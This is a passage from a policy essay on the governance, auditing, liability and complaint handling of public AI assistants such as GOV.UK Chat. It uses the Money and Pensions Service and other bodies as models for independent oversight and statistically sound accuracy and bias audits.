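| Arm's-length body (Money and Pensions Service) | The minister appoints the chair and non-executives and approves the executives | The minister can remove non-executives on grounds listed in law | Its staff, unless the minister issues a direction |
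| Foundation (Germany's patient advice service) | Its statutes decide; patient organisations propose the executive board | Usually its supervisory council | Its staff |
| User-governed non-profit | Its members, by election | Its members, by voting | Its staff, under rules the members can change |
| Chartered body (the BBC) | Ministers choose the chair and four of up to 14 members; the board chooses the rest | Whoever the charter names | Its staff; the charter protects editorial decisions |

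GOV.UK Chat is the only AI assistant in the table. For the other services, the last column assumes that they would treat an assistant's instructions like their other content.

A ministry's own team is the quickest form of governance to set up and the easiest for elected politicians to control. At the Government Digital Service, the people who build GOV.UK Chat also write its instructions, choose and rank its sources, and run most of the tests, with help from other parts of government. Choosing the sources gives them considerable editorial power. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and according to DSIT the assistant searches only about 100,000 of them. The team excludes the rest mainly because they may contain personal data, but also because it considers some unsuitable for a chatbot. These decisions look sensible, but nobody outside government has to agree to them, and a minister who wanted a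 page left out would only have to persuade civil servants in the same department.

An arm's-length body makes this harder. Under the *Financial Guidance and Claims Act 2018*, the minister can remove a non-executive member of the Money and Pensions Service for reasons such as a conflict of interest, bankruptcy, dishonesty, misconduct or failure to do the job, but disagreeing with the minister is not one of them. The protection is limited because "unfit" is a flexible word and because terms last only four or five years, so a minister can wait for a term to end and appoint someone else.

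The FCA, a regulator, appointed the Money Advice Service's board members and could remove them, and it needed the Treasury's approval only for the chair and chief executive, according to Better Regulation's *Ensuring exercise of consumer financial education function etc*. Despite this separation, ministers were still able to abolish the service.

A foundation's independence depends on its statutes, so German critics objected when the insurers' association drafted the statutes of the patient advice foundation. Members of a non-profit can vote out a board that neglects them, but few vote. If an organisation had 50,000 members and 2% of them voted, 501 votes would win a contest between two candidates, and a company with a stake in the result could find that many supporters.

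The BBC's charter protects its editorial decisions from ministers, but ministers still set the licence fee that funds the BBC. The current charter also expires at the end of 2027, so the BBC has to negotiate its future with whichever government is in office.

### What arm's-length status did for the Money and Pensions Service

The *Departmental Review of the Money and Pensions Service (MaPS)* (2021) provides the most detailed evidence on the arm's-length form. Tom McPhail led it with a small team from the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers agreed his terms of reference and discussed his recommendations with him before publication, so the review is better evidence of what the departments wanted from the service than of what its users got.

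Cabinet Office guidance says a public body may be kept outside a ministry if its work needs outside technical expertise, needs complete political impartiality, or involves establishing facts independently of ministers. McPhail discussed only the expertise test and concluded that the service passed it, although impartiality and independence matter most to a citizen in dispute with the state.

He reported "a disconnect between MaPS and the sponsoring departments". Ministers could not see clearly what the service was achieving, and its priorities differed from theirs. Some of this was ordinary trouble in a new organisation. The first chief executive left quickly, about 22% of staff left in 2019, and the service spent only £140.4 million of its £175.7 million budget for 2020/21. It delivered 64% of the debt advice it had forecast, partly because the government's furlough scheme had delayed people's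 need for it. But an independent body's priorities will sometimes differ from its ministers', so their complaint is also mild evidence that the service's status gave it some freedom.

The remedies reduced that freedom. McPhail recommended that the service align its plans with the policy priorities of the two departments that oversee it. The departments had already run a "teach-in" for the service's staff on working in an arm's-length body. Everyone involved accepted all 19 recommendations. Ministers also have to agree the board's strategy and funding plan, according to a Money and Pensions Service board role description. In 2021 the service could move no more than 10% of its allocated money between activities funded by the financial services levy.

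McPhail called the impartiality of Pension Wise essential and reported no attempt by ministers or levy payers to change what guiders told people. He also asked the service to research whether commercial organisations could deliver Pension Wise, provided it stayed impartial. Given the German experience with Sanvartis, commercial delivery would need great care.

Users had no representative on the board. McPhail found that its members knew about business, policy and academia but that none had recent experience of front-line work, and he recommended appointing someone who did. The Money and Pensions Service was still looking for such a non-executive in its annual report, signed in March 2026. The present chair was a director of Lloyds Banking Group for nine years, and another non-executive works at HSBC. Such people understand the industry. The law requires them to declare conflicts of interest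 and normally to withdraw from the decisions concerned, but it does not reserve a board seat for users.

### Rules for keeping control honest

Ministers and levy payers, as funders, can reasonably decide an assistant's budget and which subjects it covers, but a separate, named editor should decide what its answers contain. The 2018 Act requires the minister to publish directions to the Money and Pensions Service, but not guidance. A law for a public assistant should require ministers to publish both, and should forbid them to dictate the answer to a question of fact. Ministers could choose a minority of the board, with user organisations choosing the rest. Staggered terms for board members, and dismissal only for cause, would also help. Frazier and Reddie take both ideas from the US Sentencing Commission, which sets sentencing policy for the federal courts.

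Contracts should be public. The Money and Pensions Service's *Publication scheme* covers its contracts and tenders, spending over £25,000 and board minutes. For GOV.UK Chat, DSIT's transparency record names Anthropic as the supplier and describes the company's advice and engineering support, but gives no price. It lists the procurement route only as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". Price matters because suppliers offer introductory terms. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an October 2026 agreement that gives US government partners a 40% discount, and taxpayers could see from a published contract when a discount like that ends. The contract should also let the operator leave if the supplier is sold, which might have helped the German insurers' association when Sanvartis changed owners.

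An operator could employ its editors, testers and advisers permanently and sign shorter contracts for the AI model, which it can replace more easily. The time limit on the contract for Germany's patient advice service added to staff turnover there. In Britain, exit interviews linked departures from the Money and Pensions Service to the merger into an arm's-length body and to unstable leadership, so reorganisation can drive staff away too.

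The operator should not choose or pay its auditor. Germany's Federal Audit Office, which has no stake in the patient advice service, was more critical of it than the auditor hired to monitor it. At the Money and Pensions Service, the most independent check is done every year by the Comptroller and Auditor General, who works for Parliament, but it covers the accounts and not the answers the service gives. The FCA reviews the service's standards every three years, and the accountancy firm PwC does its internal audits under contract.

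AI companies are setting up checks of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. These evaluators should find problems that outsiders would miss, but Accenture is a business partner of the company it will evaluate. For a public assistant, the legislature could fund a state audit office to choose the testers and replace them every few years.

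### Publishing the instructions and sources

An outside audit would start with a public record of what the assistant is told to do and what it may read. Britain already has part of this. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* requires central government departments to describe the algorithmic tools they use, with some exemptions, and encourages other public bodies to do the same. GOV.UK Chat's record gives the exact model version and how long the system keeps questions. But the record lists no update since 7 October 2025 and still describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, although every user of the app now has access.

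A published change log would let outsiders check how the assistant is changed. Each entry would give the old and new wording of its instructions, the date, who asked for the change, who approved it and why. The log would also cover the list of source documents, the rules for ranking them, the filters and the model version, because a change to any of these can alter an answer. For example, an entry might record that on 3 March an official deleted the instruction to mention appeal deadlines because the benefits department wanted shorter answers. Benefits advisers who read that entry would probably object within a day.

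Auditors would also need to know that the published instructions are the ones in use. The operator's software can store a fingerprint of the instructions with every answer. The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the text, that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can then calculate the fingerprint of the published version and compare the two.

### Mystery shopping and its margins of error

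The next step is for mystery shoppers to question the assistant as the public does, using ordinary phones and accounts so the operator could not recognise them and treat them differently. Some questions would be a random sample of real ones, with identifying details removed. GOV.UK Chat's system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so it has real questions to sample. Independent advisers would write the others, including some that leave out a fact the assistant ought to ask for.

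Specialists would write the reference answers from the law and official rules, not only from the pages the assistant reads, so the audit would also catch mistakes on GOV.UK itself. Two specialists would independently mark each of the assistant's answers, and a third would settle disagreements. The auditors would count refusals separately and repeat some questions on different days and in different words.

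Suppose the auditors cover 22 subjects with 56 questions each, or 1,232 questions in all. If the assistant answers 88% of them, as GOV.UK Chat does within its scope, they have 1,084 answers to mark, about 50 per subject. Suppose they judge 90% accurate. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of accurate answers and n is the number marked. With p at 0.9 and n at 1,084, the margin is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. With 50 answers it is about 8 points. The table adds the cost of marking, at the same £13 or so per answer as in the estimate of running costs.

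| Answers marked | Margin of error at 90% accuracy | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one subject) | ±8.3 points | £670 |
| 385 (one subject) | ±3.0 points | £5,100 |
| 1,084 (all subjects) | ±1.8 points | £14,500 |
| 8,470 (385 on each of 22 subjects) | ±0.6 points | £113,000 |

The audit of 1,084 answers was easily large enough to distinguish 90% overall accuracy from 85%, but its estimate for tax alone would be much less precise. The simple formula is also rough for small samples. If 45 of 50 tax answers were accurate, the Wilson interval, a more careful method, would put the true figure between about 79% and 96%. An official who announced that the assistant was "90% accurate on tax" would be claiming more than the test could support.

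Asking the same number of questions on every subject also makes the overall score less precise, because the public asks about some subjects more than others. If three popular subjects made up half of real questions, the auditors would have to give them more weight in the overall score, and the margin of error would grow from 1.8 to about 2.6 points.

Auditors should also expect some subjects to score badly by chance. Even if the assistant were exactly 90% accurate on all 22 subjects, there would be a 42% chance that at least one scored 80% or lower on 50 answers. Auditors should therefore retest the worst subjects with new questions before calling them unsafe. Repeating the old questions would measure how consistent the answers are, but it would not reduce the margin of error much, since most answers would be the same.

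All these margins reflect only sampling error. They don't account for marking mistakes by specialists or for test questions that are easier than the ones the public asks.

### Pairs of questions

An assistant can be 90% accurate and still make most of its mistakes in the state's favour. To test for this, auditors can write pairs of questions that differ only in a detail that changes who gains from the correct answer. For example, two women could ask whether they can keep their winter fuel payment, which has an income limit of £35,000. They could use the same words, except that one gives her total taxable income as £34,000 and the other as £36,000. The correct answer lets the first woman keep her money and requires the second to give it back.

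Suppose the auditors ask 200 such pairs on many different rules, with these invented results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 165 |
| Right only when the rule favoured the state | 20 |
| Right only when the rule favoured the citizen | 8 |
| Wrong both times | 7 |

The assistant gave 358 correct answers out of 400, or 89.5%, which would look fine in an ordinary audit. McNemar's test checks for bias using only the 28 pairs in which the two results differed, because the 172 pairs with matching results provide no evidence about bias. If the assistant were unbiased, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 3.6% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would occur more than half the time, so a 16 to 12 result would not be evidence of bias.

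A significant result would not prove that anyone intended the bias, because official pages may explain people's duties more fully than their rights. To look for the cause, the auditors could use the change log to run the same pairs on the instructions from before and after a particular edit. The operator should correct the bias whatever caused it.

The same design would work for an assistant that compares annuities. The two cases in each pair would differ in whether the company with the better offer pays the levy or advertises with the model supplier.

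After each audit, the auditors should publish the questions, answers and marks, and write new questions for the next one so that the operator can't prepare for the test. They also need the power to suspend the assistant's answers on a subject. New York's MyCity chatbot stayed online for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

Someone who acted on GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about giving a house to a sister could owe thousands of pounds in capital gains tax. DSIT's terms and conditions for the assistant make users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers. The transparency record offers no route of appeal, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions. A human guidance provider, by contrast, is liable for the accuracy of its information, so moving guidance to an assistant can shift the risk of a mistake to the citizen.

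British law might still make the government liable for careless answers from GOV.UK Chat. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that people who give information carelessly can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it. The bank in that case was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility, much as GOV.UK Chat's terms do. However, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair disclaimers unenforceable and counts government departments as businesses. A user could also argue that relying on GOV.UK is reasonable, since the Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) cites polling in which GOV.UK was the most recognised digital service in the country. No court appears to have ruled on this for a government chatbot. Whatever a court decided about damages, a user who underpaid tax because of a wrong answer would still owe it, although British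 law does not penalise an error that a taxpayer made despite taking reasonable care.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost a benefit would have to rely on their own country's law about official mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. It has stricter rules for systems that authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but these probably don't apply to an assistant that only explains the rules.

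American law is the least generous. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes claims based on misrepresentation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder with a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it. Navy staff gave him an out-of-date rule, so he took extra work and lost six months of his pension. The Supreme Court held that he could not have the money because Congress had not authorised the payment. The result would probably be the same if the wrong answer came from America.gov.

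Private companies have had less success in denying responsibility for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misled about bereavement fares.

### How a complaint should reach a person

Users of the GOV.UK app can send feedback in the app or through a contact form, according to the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025). The Money and Pensions Service has a fuller complaints procedure, which ends with the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. None of its complaints reached the Ombudsman in 2024/25. That could mean the service resolves complaints well, but people also can't complain about mistakes they never discover.

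The ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't force a government to pay it. In March 2024 it found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their state pension age. It recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each, but the government refused in December to pay them.

A better system for an assistant would have these steps:

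1. Every answer carries a reference number, and the user can save a copy with the date and sources.
2. A button beside the answer sends a complaint to a named team, which must reply within, say, ten working days.
3. A specialist who did not build the assistant decides whether the answer was wrong.
4. If it was, the operator corrects the cause, publishes the mistake and warns other people who received the same answer, where it can reach them without keeping more personal data.
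5. The department concerned puts the user back where they would have been with the right answer, for example by accepting a late appeal or waiving a penalty.
6. If the user is still unhappy, an ombudsman can make a binding award up to a fixed limit.

Restoring someone's position would need legislation, particularly in the United States after *Richmond*. The operator should compensate the user, because a citizen can't be expected to work out whether the error came from the model, the instructions or the page. The operator could then recover the money from the model supplier by contract if the supplier was at fault.

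This could be expensive, and some people would claim to have relied on an answer they never read. The saved copy deals with part of the problem. A cap on awards would deal with more of it, and would also make a nervous operator less tempted to have the assistant refuse every difficult question.

### Does independence weaken democratic control?

Voters can remove a minister but not the editor of an arm's-length body. If the editor's staff share a political outlook, they could favour it for years while calling themselves impartial. Ministers may also have to defend in Parliament an answer they had no power to change. These are good reasons to let politicians decide the assistant's purpose, budget and subjects, and to let the legislature replace the whole arrangement with a new law. Britain abolished the Money Advice Service that way, which shows that a legally independent body is still subject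 to political control.

The reasons are much weaker for individual answers. A minister who thinks an answer is wrong could send the editor a public request with evidence, and the editor would have to reply publicly within a few days. If they still disagreed, the minister could have a short statement shown beside the answer, labelled as the government's view. With the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, parents would still have seen a misleading claim, but they would also have seen whose claim it was, next to the evidence against it.

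Paired questions also protect the government, because they would expose an assistant that favoured claimants as readily as one that favoured the state. Elected politicians would then have better evidence against an unaccountable editor than they now have against most public bodies.

### Would open instructions help people cheat?

The Government Digital Service considered this objection when it decided to publish most of GOV.UK Chat's code but keep the assistant's instructions private, as *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* records. Its tests had found that reading the instructions would give a significant advantage to people trying to make the assistant misbehave. This is real evidence from the people who would have to deal with the attacks.

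The size of the harm depends on what the assistant can do. Someone who tricks GOV.UK Chat into a rude answer sees it themselves and may post a screenshot, which would embarrass the government but take nothing from anyone else. A claimant gains nothing by reading the instructions, because the assistant explains published rules and does not decide claims. But if an agent could submit forms or change bank details, its operator would have good reason to keep more of its defences private.

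An operator could therefore publish the editorial part of the text, which covers when the assistant should decline a question, what it must mention and which sources it prefers. It could keep the security part private, such as the wording of filters that catch attacks, but show the auditor all of it. The Government Digital Service already keeps its private material in a separate software package, so dividing it further should be possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone some way towards this by publishing long documents about how their models should behave.

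It is hard to decide what counts as security. The Government Digital Service also withholds "any configuration that provides a reputational risk", which is too broad for a public assistant. That would cover an instruction to avoid a subject that embarrasses a minister, and the public would want to see such an instruction. The auditor, not the operator, should decide which passages stay private, and should publish how many there are and when each last changed.
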